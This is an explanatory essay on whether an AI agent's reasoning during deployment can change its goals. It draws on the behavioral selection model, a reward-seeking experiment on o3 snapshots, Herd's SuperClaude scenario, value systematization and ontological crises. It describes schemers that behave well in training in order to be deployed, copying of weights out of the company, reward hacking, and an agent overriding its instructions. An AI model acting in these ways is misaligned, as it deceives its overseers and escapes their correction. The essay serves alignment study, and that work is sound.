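# How deliberation during deployment can change an AI system's goals

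## How training selects a model's motivations

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their behaviour from training. Researchers who want to predict what a model will pursue usually start from what its training rewarded. But a model can also write pages of reasoning before it acts, and some of that reasoning may concern its own goals. How far such reasoning can change what the model pursues is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

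A hypothetical coding agent writes and runs software with little supervision. Its developer trained it on thousands of programming exercises and rewarded it whenever its code passed a set of automatic tests. On the third day of repairing a customer's payroll system, it finds a test that expects last year's tax rate. It can write code that passes the test or code that pays people correctly, and before choosing, it reasons in writing about what the work is for. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd imagines a more capable agent, a future "SuperClaude" that thinks at length about complex problems and ends up reasoning about its own goals too.

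The model consists of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model, which determine how it responds to text. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to R × ∇ log p(action | context), where R is the score, called the reward, and ∇ log p is the direction of change in the weights that most raises the probability of the action just taken.

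The reward used in training can be very simple. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists only two kinds of reward, one for accuracy and one for keeping to a format. In programming, accuracy meant code that compiled and ran correctly. DeepSeek didn't use a second neural network as a judge, partly because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. The model wrote out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before its answer, and its responses grew longer as training went on. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), habits such as "reflection" and trying other approaches arose from the training itself. Reflection here means going back over a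 step in a solution, whereas the debate about goals uses the word more narrowly, for a system's deliberation about its own goals, values or nature. The DeepSeek result doesn't show that training on tests produces reflection in this narrower sense.

When the customer starts the coding agent, a computer runs one copy of the model, called an instance. The instance's context is everything it can read at a given moment: the instructions, the payroll files, the test results, and its chain of thought so far. Many instances can run from the same weights, each with a different context, and the weights usually don't change while the agent works.

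### From reward to influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) puts the common way of inferring a model's motives from its training into a single framework. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that influences the model's actions. One example is a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. A pattern has influence to the degree that the model would have acted differently without it. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest, only as an illustration, that one could measure this influence by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the model's actions change.

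Some patterns are motivations. A motivation, in this sense, favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to some outcome X, which can be as large as long-run power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about experience or about whether any part of the network is structured like a desire.

The framework then makes two claims. A cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to its own selection, and prior likelihoods, meaning everything that makes some patterns easier to arrive at than others, also affect which ones a model ends up with. For the first claim Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph. For a coding agent whose reward adds up the tests it passes and a score from a reward model (a second model that grades the work), the main line of the graph runs:

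actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run effects

Selection happens through the arrow from reward to influence. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in a well-rewarded attempt more likely, and in doing so strengthens the patterns inside the model that favoured them. Deployment here means any period in which the model does real work, inside or outside the company.

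One uses the graph by working out which actions a pattern would choose, then following the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence. If the pattern is a motivation to seek X, a quicker way is to find X on the graph and see how it relates to selection. A model that seeks reward will get reward, which increases the motivation's influence. The relation can also be indirect. Suppose a model is motivated to raise the reward figure recorded in a log file. If it edits the log, the motivation gains no influence, because the training algorithm never reads the log. If the model can't edit the log and the best way to raise the figure is to pass tests, the same motivation does gain influence. The fitness of a motivation, meaning how strongly training favours it, can therefore depend on what the model is able to do as well as on what it seeks.

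### Three kinds of motivation that fit equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation at the top of this graph. The first kind, which they call fitness-seekers, pursue selection itself or something very close to it. The familiar example is the reward-seeker. Another is the influence-seeker, which would give up reward now to stay in place. A developer could tell these two apart with an "honest test", a credible offer of high reward for doing something plainly harmful. The reward-seeker accepts, while the influence-seeker declines because it expects the developers to remove any AI that accepts.

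Schemers want to be selected because it helps them reach a further goal. The standard example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. To get the power it needs for that, it behaves in training in whatever way gets it deployed. Almost any other long-term goal could lead to the same behavior. Schemers are not always perfectly fit, because such a system may see a better route to its goal than deployment, such as copying its own weights out of the company, and lose influence by trying it.

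The last kind is a patchwork of narrow drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. A model might have one drive to pass the tests in a certain kind of exercise and another to flatter the user in a certain kind of conversation. No single drive has to lead to high reward in every situation. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model that Anthropic researchers built for study, which cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. Varied training makes patchworks less likely, because a narrow drive doesn't help in an unfamiliar exercise, while a general motive still does, so training strengthens it. But if a developer uses only a few scoring methods, a model may need only a few drives to score as high as possible on all of them.

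If the reward-seeker, the schemer and the patchwork were each in the payroll agent's place during training and faced a faulty test, all three would pass it, so we can't tell them apart from the training record. The reward-seeker would pass the test for the reward, the schemer in order to reach deployment, and the patchwork because it has a drive for passing tests.

A model with the motivation its developer intended might earn less reward than models with other motivations. If it wants to write correct software, it will sometimes fail a faulty test that the others pass. On this account, training pushes against intended motivations wherever the reward differs from what the developer meant to reward. Developers can fix the tests. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training to permit what the reward favours, so that a model that exploits a faulty test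 is at least still following instructions.

None of this makes the intended motive a lost cause, because fitness is only half of the prediction. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the whole to Bayesian inference, roughly:

chance of a motivation after training ∝ prior likelihood × how strongly training favours its behaviour

Developers stop training models before their behaviour perfectly fits what training rewards, and many current models probably finish training without ever having tried some of the reward hacks open to them. These models stay closer to the human text they first learned from. A developer's description of the intended character may also make that character easy for training to find. A bias towards simplicity may favour motives that apply everywhere, such as reward-seeking and scheming. A bias towards speed counts against scheming, because a schemer has to work out each time why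 good behaviour serves its goal. One common argument is that schemers are likely because many different goals would lead a model to scheme. A commenter on the essay objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. That seems right to me as a criticism of counting alone, and it leaves the prior probability of scheming unknown.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, reports that random or incorrect rewards worked like correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In those cases, the gain probably came from something the model already had rather than from what the reward singled out, which suggests that the prior can matter a great deal.

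Developers also test models before release and retrain those that look bad, which is a second round of selection. This weeds out reward-seekers that misbehave for a reward offered in an honest test. It is weaker against schemers, which have a reason to look good under inspection.

### Evidence that the motive matters

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) presents a way to separate motives that ordinary behaviour doesn't distinguish. The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both sets described only what each party prefers, never how AI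 models behave, so that the copies would learn a belief rather than imitate a behaviour. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The models were snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which lowered the rate.

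This is good evidence that behaviour in these snapshots came to depend more on beliefs about the grader as training went on. However, it covers a narrow set of tasks, and the snapshots were not finished products. The method also does not distinguish a reward-seeker, which pursues reward for its own sake, from a schemer, which pursues it as a means to another end.

### What the selection model leaves out

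Everything so far concerns patterns that training strengthened or weakened, but the payroll agent's question about what its work is for arises after training. In an appendix, Mallen and Shlegeris allow that long reasoning, building on itself as human culture does, could produce preferences "quite divorced from behavioral selection pressures", though they call discussion of the subject speculative.

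Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, recommended it in a comment but noted that it does not cover reflection, which he expects to be among the main forces shaping the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen came to a similar view, writing in May 2026 that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He still thought the model quite predictive in the short to medium term, partly because present systems tend to lose coherence over very long contexts. Both men were making informed judgements about future systems without offering measurements.

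Selection during training partly shapes how a model deliberates, because models reason there too, and a style of reasoning that lowers the score will weaken. But this only affects reasoning about questions that come up in training. An exercise that ends when the tests pass doesn't reward the coding agent for asking what tests are for, or teach it how to answer.

One can also extend the graph to models that keep learning after release. When a reader asked about such models, Mallen suggested replacing "influence through deployment" with influence at a particular time, then modeling all the causes up to that time. This works as a way to organize the causes, but someone still has to identify them, and if reflection is one of them, the graph does not show what motivations it will produce.

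### Three ways to change course

Suppose the payroll agent behaves differently after its deliberation. There are at least three things that could have happened.

The reasoning may have *revealed* a disposition already in the weights. Suppose training left the agent with a drive to satisfy graders. The agent then concludes that nobody will ever check this part of the payroll code, and it stops taking care. Its aim is the same, but a new belief has changed how it acts. The o3 snapshots are a case of this kind, although the model acquired the belief through extra training by the researchers, not through its own reasoning.

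The agent may instead *reinterpret* its goal. It first took "make the tests pass" literally, but now concludes that the tests are a proxy for calculating pay correctly. It therefore writes the code with this year's tax rate and reports the failing test. The wording of the goal is the same, but different outcomes now satisfy it.

The model may instead adopt a new goal that no ordinary reading of its original task calls for. For example, it might decide that payroll software should serve the people on the payroll, and start rounding their overtime up against its instructions.

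The line between revealing a goal and adopting a new one is not sharp, because someone can always claim that the agent was already disposed to follow its arguments wherever they led. Mallen and Shlegeris's definition permits this claim, since, as they point out, it can describe any behaviour as a collection of drives towards the actions the model takes. The distinction therefore has to rest on what an observer could have predicted. If the old disposition and the new belief are enough to predict the new behaviour, and correcting the belief restores the old behaviour, the reasoning revealed a goal. If the agent keeps working for the new outcome even where something else would better serve the old goal, on any reading of that goal, it is more useful to say that the agent adopted a new one. Few experiments run both checks, and a change in what a model writes about its goals passes neither, because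 the model's actions may stay the same.

### How long a change lasts

How long a conclusion lasts depends on where it is kept. It may affect only one reply if the software then discards the chain of thought. It may last for a whole task if the text stays in the context, because the agent rereads it at every step until the task ends or the software trims the context.

An agent's conclusion may go into stored memory. If the payroll agent writes "tests are only a proxy for correct pay" in its notes, an instance that opens the notes next week starts from that conclusion without having done the reasoning itself. Herd's scenario assumes only limited long-term memory, just enough for the agent's conclusions about its goals to have lasting effects. If many instances share one memory, a conclusion can also spread between them.

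Finally, the new motive may enter the weights if the developer trains the model further on records of its work. Deleting the notes would then not undo the change. Selection would also act on the motive again, since further reinforcement learning will strengthen or weaken it depending on the behaviour it causes.

The two distinctions are independent. An agent can adopt a startling new goal for a single answer, or keep a modest reinterpretation of an existing goal in a notes file for a year.

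### Why frozen weights do not settle the matter

An obvious objection is that a deployed model's motivations cannot change because its weights do not. A commenter on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* says that models have no plasticity after training, apart from what they pick up from their context, and that this is "way too weak to matter".

A model's weights determine how it turns contexts into actions, so the same weights can produce different actions in different contexts. A reasoning model writes part of its own context, which means its reasoning can change how it acts.

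Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make the relation between context and weights exact. Language models consist of stacked blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes information from the context into a vector for the current token (a word or piece of a word), and a small network then processes that vector, beginning by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Call the attention layer's output *a* when the model reads the token alone, and *a* + *d* when it also reads the context. With the context, the network works on W(*a* + *d*). Dherin and colleagues looked for a change M to the weights that would give the same result without the context, so that (W + M)*a* = W(*a* + *d*). The smallest such change is

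M = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying M by *a* gives W*d*, exactly what the context had contributed. In this sense reading a context is equivalent to a small edit of the weights. (Real models also have connections that skip over layers, and for those the equivalent edit includes an added vector.)

The computer never makes the edit, and M differs from token to token, so there is no single altered model to save. The identity also holds for any text, even in an untrained network, so it can't be used to predict whether a given argument will shift a given motive. The paper's experiments concern learning simple linear functions from examples. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), extends the mathematics but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work. The equivalence does show that fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour.

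The commenter's complaint was mainly that models that cannot change their weights learn no new skills after release, which may be largely true. But changing a goal can take much less than learning a skill. The payroll agent, for example, can already write the code for either tax rate. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes agents that are built by calling a language model repeatedly and whose goals are stored as sentences people can read. It argues that such agents are easier to understand and align. However, a person can rewrite a goal stored in a text file, and so can the agent if it has permission to edit the file.

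## Theoretical arguments that reasoning can change goals

An agent with permission to edit its own goals may never have a reason to do so. Most theoretical work on the subject tries to provide one by describing a train of thought that a well-behaved agent could start during its ordinary work and that could lead it to pursue a different goal. The agent might ask what its instructions are for, imagine situations it has never met, try to reconcile conflicting values, or notice something about its options that it had overlooked. These arguments are about what could happen, and some are much better worked out than others.

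### Asking what a goal is for

In Herd's scenario, published in September 2025, SuperClaude works about as well as a smart, focused person and is helpful, harmless and honest, as its developer trained it to be. Herd also assumes that its weights contain no secret aim when it starts work, so anything that goes wrong must come from its thinking.

A user wants to know how good a product is. SuperClaude decides to sort the reviews, separating real from fake and useful from useless. After a lot of sorting, it asks itself why it is doing this and recalls that the point was to judge the product. It judges the product and asks why again, and the answer is that the user wanted to know. It could now hand over the results, or it could go on to ask why it was doing what the user wanted.

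Herd gives several reasons to expect that some agents will sometimes go on to ask that question. Agents do better on long tasks when they can move up and down a hierarchy of subgoals, so training builds the habit of asking what each subgoal serves. The user's request differs from a subgoal only in being labeled as the top goal. Agents also have a practical reason to identify the parent goal that their current goal serves, because an agent that misunderstands it can spend days on the wrong thing. But nobody has written down a parent goal for the user's request. Whatever makes the agent follow instructions lies in its weights, so it has to work out for itself why it follows them, though it needs to do this only once if it has even a little memory.

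Herd claims that understanding its goal is useful to an agent, and that a network's representation of any complicated goal will be vague enough to leave a lot to understand. He grants that questioning a goal in order to replace it doesn't help achieve it, since an agent whose job is to fetch the coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else.

Herd thinks the outcome is very hard to predict, and he lists a range of conclusions that SuperClaude might reach. It might decide that its goal is whatever its developers meant by helpful, harmless and honest, which would leave its goal unchanged. It might decide that "helpfulness" was only a habit of doing what earlier text in its context suggests, and that it can supply such text without any humans. It might rank harmlessness above everything else and infer that it should force people to be safe. If a script keeps inserting a goal into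 its context, it might treat that goal as attempted mind control. It might decide to devote itself to its current research report. It might also conclude that it has no top-level goal and needn't worry about that. Herd doubts that this last conclusion would be stable, because sooner or later someone will tell the agent to pursue a goal as well as it possibly can.

The title of his essay has the agent "discover" misalignments, as if the answer were already in the weights. His argument doesn't need that. If training left the agent's top-level goal vague, there is no settled fact for it to find, and its reasoning makes the goal definite instead of uncovering it. The two cases differ in a way that someone could test. If the weights contain a definite answer, many instances that reason separately should tend to agree, and if they don't, the instances may scatter. (Agreement would be weaker evidence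 than scatter, since a shared habit of argument could produce it too.)

Herd gets from "hard to predict" to "probably misaligned" by counting the goals that would explain a current model's good behaviour. He suspects that the intended goal is no more likely than all the others together. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, suggested further candidates to him, such as wanting the person who wrote an instruction to *believe* that the agent has followed it. Herd calls the estimate "incredibly inexact", and it is open to the same objection as the counting argument for scheming. He also allows that closer inspection of a goal might change only its nuances and boundary cases.

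The obvious objection to this argument is that training should discourage an agent from questioning its goal, since an agent that stops in the middle of a long exercise to reconsider its purpose will often fail the exercise. Herd replies that reinforcement learning corrects only what a model does. If a model often abandons its task, training pushes it strongly to stop doing so, but the push ends once the behavior does. Training should therefore make the model about as resistant to questioning its goal as the exercises require, with no margin for a stronger reason to question it during deployment.

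The first half of this reply follows from the mathematics, but the second half is a guess about generalization. A model that learned to stay on task across thousands of varied exercises may have learned a general habit, and Herd gives no particular reason to expect that habit to be limited to the exercises. Developers could also provoke such reasoning during training and penalize it. Herd thinks this might work, but he doesn't expect them to do it thoroughly, and he finds it implausible that an agent could analyse every complicated system it meets except itself.

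Herd argues that language models are freer than people to reason their way to a new interpretation of their goals, so aaa well-meaning model may not reach well-meaning conclusions. Kind people mostly do, and a kind child seldom becomes a cruel adult. Herd, who trained in cognitive neuroscience, attributes this to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which keep working while a person thinks. He argues that language models lack these mechanisms and that what we call their values are closer to cognitive habits. This may be right, but he infers it from architecture and has not measured how firmly a model's habits constrain its conclusions.

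He put the questions to Claude Opus 4.1 in one long session. The model could reason about all the considerations he raises and came up with many of them independently, though it needed a lot of prodding to go deep. A 2025 model can therefore reach these arguments, but the session did not test whether it would look for them in the middle of a job. The closest study he could find, by Lucassen and colleagues, tested only whether models move sensibly from a subgoal to its parent goal.

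### Imagined situations

Herd notes that people commonly test a decision on cases that haven't happened. If a stranger asks you for five dollars, you might wonder what you would do the next time, and the hundred times after that. People rarely ask how a principle would apply if they ran the world, because they don't expect to run it. A capable agent might find that question more relevant.

Training fits a model's behaviour to a set of examples. On cases that resemble those examples, the model will probably behave much as it did in training. But many rules fit the same examples, and on very different cases the model's behaviour depends on which rule it happened to learn. Researchers call the move from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones a distribution shift. The shift usually comes from outside the model, for example when a customer uses it for something new. But an agent that reasons can also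 cause the shift itself, by writing an unfamiliar case into its own context.

For example, suppose a developer trains an assistant on conversations in which it should do no harm. Two rules fit all of them: *don't cause harm*, and *keep the total amount of harm low*. The assistant only answers questions, so it can't prevent harm by overruling somebody, and the two rules always lead to the same answer. A city then uses the assistant to time its traffic lights. While planning, it considers what it would do if it controlled the whole road network. It would let people drive if it followed the first rule, but take away their cars if it followed the second. The assistant writes down its conclusion, which depends on the rule it learned, and that text will be in its context when it sets the lights.

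By the test of prediction and correction, this reveals a disposition rather than creating one. The rule was already in the weights, and real control of the roads would eventually have brought it out. Herd concedes this, since a capable agent will encounter broader situations whether or not it imagines them. But reasoning can make the fault appear earlier, while the agent is still adjusting traffic lights rather than after it has gained power. Whether that is good or bad depends a lot on whether anyone reads the agent's notes.

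Herd argues that a verdict on an imagined future can affect what an agent does now, because agents plan. They compare the later results of the things they could do today, partly to avoid regret. The traffic agent, for example, might start collecting data on private cars. This seems plausible for an agent that expects the imagined situation to arise. It seems much less plausible for one that treats the situation as a thought experiment, just as a person can hold firm opinions about how to run a country and still pay their parking fines.

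Language models in particular may already be familiar with the imagined case. Human writing contains many benevolent dictators and machines that protect people against their will, mostly as warnings. A model may give the approved answer about running a city because it has read that answer many times. If it really controlled the roads, its context would consist of sensor readings and permissions, and it might behave quite differently. The result from the imagined case would then be misleadingly good.

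Developers can use this mechanism themselves, since it takes little effort to ask a model about situations it has never been in. Herd recommends eliciting this kind of reasoning during training and safety tests, but he worries that developers will miss some lines of reasoning, because there are far more than anyone can try.

### Systematizing values

An agent can come to read a single goal differently by asking about its purpose or imagining a case. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a change that involves many values at once. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to see them as examples or special cases of other values that are simpler and broader. The idea is drawn from science, where physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions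 as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. He also mentions people who turn a childhood desire to win games into a desire for large-scale achievements, and people who start with many separate worries about harm to nature and come to identify as environmentalists.

Two pressures decide how far this goes. One is simplicity. The other, which Ngo calls conservatism, is the preservation of the values and goals the agent already has. He gives no formula, but one can sketch the trade-off like this:

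cost of a new set of values = its complexity + λ × its distance from the old values

λ represents how conservative the agent is. If λ is very large, the agent keeps its current values. If λ is zero, the agent does best by valuing nothing, because having no values is the simplest option. Nobody has a good way to measure either term. Ngo points out that the distance between two sets of weights probably won't work as a measure, because a change might preserve most of a model's goals while turning some of them from ends into means.

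He expects an AI system to pick up, early in training, various values connected with whatever earned high reward. Some of these will be values that users approve of, such as obedience and honesty. Others will be values that users approve of only in some situations, or that they reward by mistake. The system could then fold several of them into one:

| Early values | Broader value that could absorb them |
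|---|---|
| Emotional connection with humans, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting |

The lower two rows may well be improvements, and Ngo says that systematization isn't necessarily bad. But he considers it the most plausible way for highly capable AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give them a reason to take over. Extreme misbehaviour conflicts with many of a system's values when it has a lot of small ones, but those values no longer restrain the system once a single broad value has absorbed them. He gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes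 a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

A change in a system's goals might not show in its behavior, because the system could keep behaving well for new reasons until it was in a position to act differently. The change could also happen after training. Ngo compares such a system to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. In that case, developers could test a model and correctly find it mostly aligned, and its goals could still change later.

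Part of Ngo's essay is about how training changes a model's weights without any deliberation. But Ngo also allows that a model could reason directly about which new values would best systematize its current ones, intending for training to later write the conclusion into its weights. One commenter accepted the theory for training but rejected it for self-reflection, arguing that a system that suddenly became able to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations without the guardrails that people have. If so, the theory is less useful for predicting where reflection leads.

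Ngo also gives reasons to expect less systematization in AI systems than in people. Brains are small and learn from little data, so people may need simplicity more than large networks do. Even people are selective, systematizing their morals but hardly ever their taste in food. Values can also become narrower. For example, a model that values resources may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its further training.

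### Why fix a conflict at all?

In a comment on the essay, Thane Ruthenis objected that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to start caring about a simple value W just because W would generate all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. People do sometimes drift into valuing the shortcut, but Ruthenis regards that as a human failing that an ideal agent would avoid.

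Ngo replied that X, Y and Z are usually not defined well enough to check anything against. An agent with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and it may not know what counts as a lie. Using a higher-level value to answer these questions changes the lower-level values. Similarly, people before Darwin had a rough idea that organisms were well suited to their surroundings, which was mixed with their theology. After Darwin, they had a different idea of fitness because they realized the old one didn't quite make sense.

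Ruthenis answered that people with conflicting rules do eventually decide, so one can represent each rule as a score for every option and add the scores. Ngo thought this only moved the vagueness into the scores, because when two rules conflict, the total is very sensitive to scores that nothing has determined.

Another commenter asked Ngo why a conflict between values needs fixing. People constantly go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, and they get by. An agent has to settle a conflict each time it arises, but it doesn't follow that it must settle it permanently. Even an agent that wants a lasting answer can add an exception to its rules. If the payroll agent finds that following instructions conflicts with paying people correctly, it can adopt the rule that correctness takes priority where tax is concerned. A further commenter pointed out that chess expertise develops this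 way, through more detailed rules with more exceptions. Conflict would then make values more complicated, which is the opposite of what Ngo predicts.

So the argument depends on the agent having a fairly strong preference for simple, general values. Ngo acknowledges this and thinks most agents have one. The commenter who had asked why conflicts need fixing suggested three reasons people might have this preference: explicit reasoning requires values that can be put into words, moral philosophers gain status from simple theories, and simple values are easier to show to one's community. The commenter wasn't sure that any of these apply to AI. The first seems to apply best, because a language model that deliberates in text has to put its values into sentences, and a sentence is usually simpler than the dispositions it describes.

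This raises doubt about whether systematizers change at all. Jan Kulveit, also commenting on the essay, said that many self-described hardcore utilitarians look to him like people with a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Someone who agreed with him compared the stated theory to a map that a person can follow against their real values, though those values are still there and the person will probably feel bad. If models are like this, a new supreme value stated in a chain of thought may be a poor guide to later conduct. But the comparison with people is loose, because a language model's statement becomes part of the context that produces its next action, and how strongly its older dispositions would counteract that statement is an open question.

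Ruthenis and Ngo also disagreed about what would count as a change. Suppose you want a certain gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and you then learn what the whole machine does. Ruthenis saw no reason for your goal to change, since everything you believed about the gear is still true. Ngo suggested that you might now care about *whichever gear drives the piston*, and not mind if someone replaced the original with a copy. Ruthenis replied that you would have discovered that you had always cared about whichever gear drives the piston, but had never had reason to consider the question. Both descriptions are consistent with everything you say and do before and after you learn what the machine does.

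### Noticing something new

*Where do preferences come from?* (Franz Dietrich and Christian List, 2010) offers a model that makes this kind of ambiguity precise. Rational choice theory, the standard account of decisions in economics, usually takes an agent's basic preferences as given and fixed. Learning new facts can at most change what the agent decides to do. Dietrich and List instead derive the basic preferences from the properties of the options that the agent attends to.

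Let M be the set of properties that currently matter to the agent, which Dietrich and List call its motivational state. The agent also has a weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties. It prefers option x to option y in state M when

{properties in M that x has} ranks above {properties in M that y has}

The weighing relation stays fixed while M varies with the situation. In one of their examples, an agent choosing a cake ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. It can have either a sweet, unhealthy cake or a healthy one that isn't sweet. If it attends only to sweetness, it takes the sweet cake. If it also attends to health, it takes the healthy one, even if it has learned nothing new about either cake.

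Deliberation can do the work of drawing attention. Suppose an agent can deliver a report that is fast but misleading, or one that is slow but accurate. It gives "fast" a weight of +2 and "misleading" a weight of −5, and no other property counts. (Weights that add up are a simplification. The model itself needs only a ranking.)

| Properties the agent notices | Fast, misleading report | Slow, accurate report | Choice |
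|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 2 | 0 | fast, misleading |
| fast, misleading | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 | slow, accurate |

At first the agent considers only that one report will be ready sooner. Then it rereads its draft and writes in its chain of thought that the draft would mislead a reader. Its preference reverses because it now considers this property too, although neither property's weight has changed. If the software later trims that sentence from the context, the preference may flip back.

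When an agent deliberates and then chooses an accurate report over a faster one that would mislead people, the deliberation may have revealed its goal or changed it. One can say that the agent was always against misleading people and had overlooked the problem, or that it used to want the fast report and now wants the accurate one. We can't settle this by pointing to a corrected false belief, because the agent may have known every relevant fact from the start.

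Dietrich and List consider two ways a defender of fixed preferences might redescribe such cases. One treats noticing as learning. On this view, the agent had stable preferences over very detailed outcomes and only updated its probabilities. They think this fails in general, because an agent that learns in the standard way must already have given some probability to every relevant outcome, so it can't have been unaware of one. Such learning also doesn't easily explain preferences that switch back and forth, or why a man fighting an alcohol addiction avoids the bar because he expects his preferences to change inside. Their earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), also concerns changes that come from experience or psychology without new information.

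The other redescription, in which the agent has stable preferences over options *as it perceives them* and its perception varies, does work. The mathematics stays the same, and the "weighing relation" is simply renamed "fundamental preference". Dietrich and List say that the choice between the two readings depends partly on the observer, and that we may need psychology to decide it. Likewise, an observer who sees only the report-writing agent's choices can't tell whether its goal has changed or its view of the options has.

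The model distinguishes a change of attention from a change of weights. Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical condition on the possible motivational states, a single weighing relation explains all of an agent's preferences exactly when two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options that share the same noticed properties. Second, starting to notice a property that neither of two options has doesn't change the agent's preference between them. If the report-writing agent still notices both properties but later chooses the fast, misleading report, no single set of weights fits both that choice and the earlier one, so something more fundamental than attention has changed.

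This makes motivations harder to predict from training. If an agent never noticed during training whether a report was misleading, then versions of it that weigh "misleading" at −5, 0, and +1 would all have behaved the same way and earned the same reward, so training could not have selected among them. The weight may still come from another source, most likely the human writing in pretraining, but nobody could infer it from the rewards. The agent may first notice the property during deployment, in the course of its own reasoning.

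Without an independent way to tell what an agent is attending to, one could add a property to M whenever a choice needs explaining, and the model would fit any choice. For example, one could say that the agent went back to the misleading report because it had started to notice that the report was urgent. Dietrich and List answer that the model becomes testable once someone makes a specific assumption about which states are possible, which situations produce them, or how the agent weighs properties. For instance, if an agent can attend to at most three properties at a time, it can sort its options into at most eight levels of preference.

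In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property count in a given situation. If you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a theorist could claim that only cup colour counted and still predict your choice correctly. One could stipulate that a property counts if it is among the agent's reasons, but then it is unclear how attention is involved.

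Experimenters can edit a language model's reasoning to insert or delete a sentence that mentions a property, then see whether the model's choice changes, which is hard to do with a person's thoughts. A change would show that the sentence matters, but not that the model had been ignoring the property before, since a property can affect the computation without appearing in the text.

### Replacing the model of the world

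All of these mechanisms assume that the agent can keep describing its options in the old terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers what happens when it can't. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to things that its new model doesn't contain, so it has to translate the goal before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world includes.

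His worked example is tiny. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to be in the cell at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc has a program look for a translation in both directions, so that each picture of the corridor predicts, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts about moves and sights. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best result of ten runs matches the cells as follows:

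| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |

The agent then values each new cell according to the old cells that correspond to it. The fifth cell gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect.

The same translation gives a less clear result for a slightly different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The new fourth cell gets a value of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent moves to the fourth cell. It has kept "one step from the right end" and given up "third from the left", which used to be the same place. Nothing in the original goal favoured either description, so the agent had to choose between them, even though it had made no mistake and had no wish to reconsider its goal.

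De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it can't handle large models of the world. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses a related problem, which is that the designers must write the goal before the agent has learned any model. Hibbard proposes specifying the objects that matter so that the description matches them in whatever model the agent learns. This helps if the match is clear, but the corridor example shows how it can be unclear.

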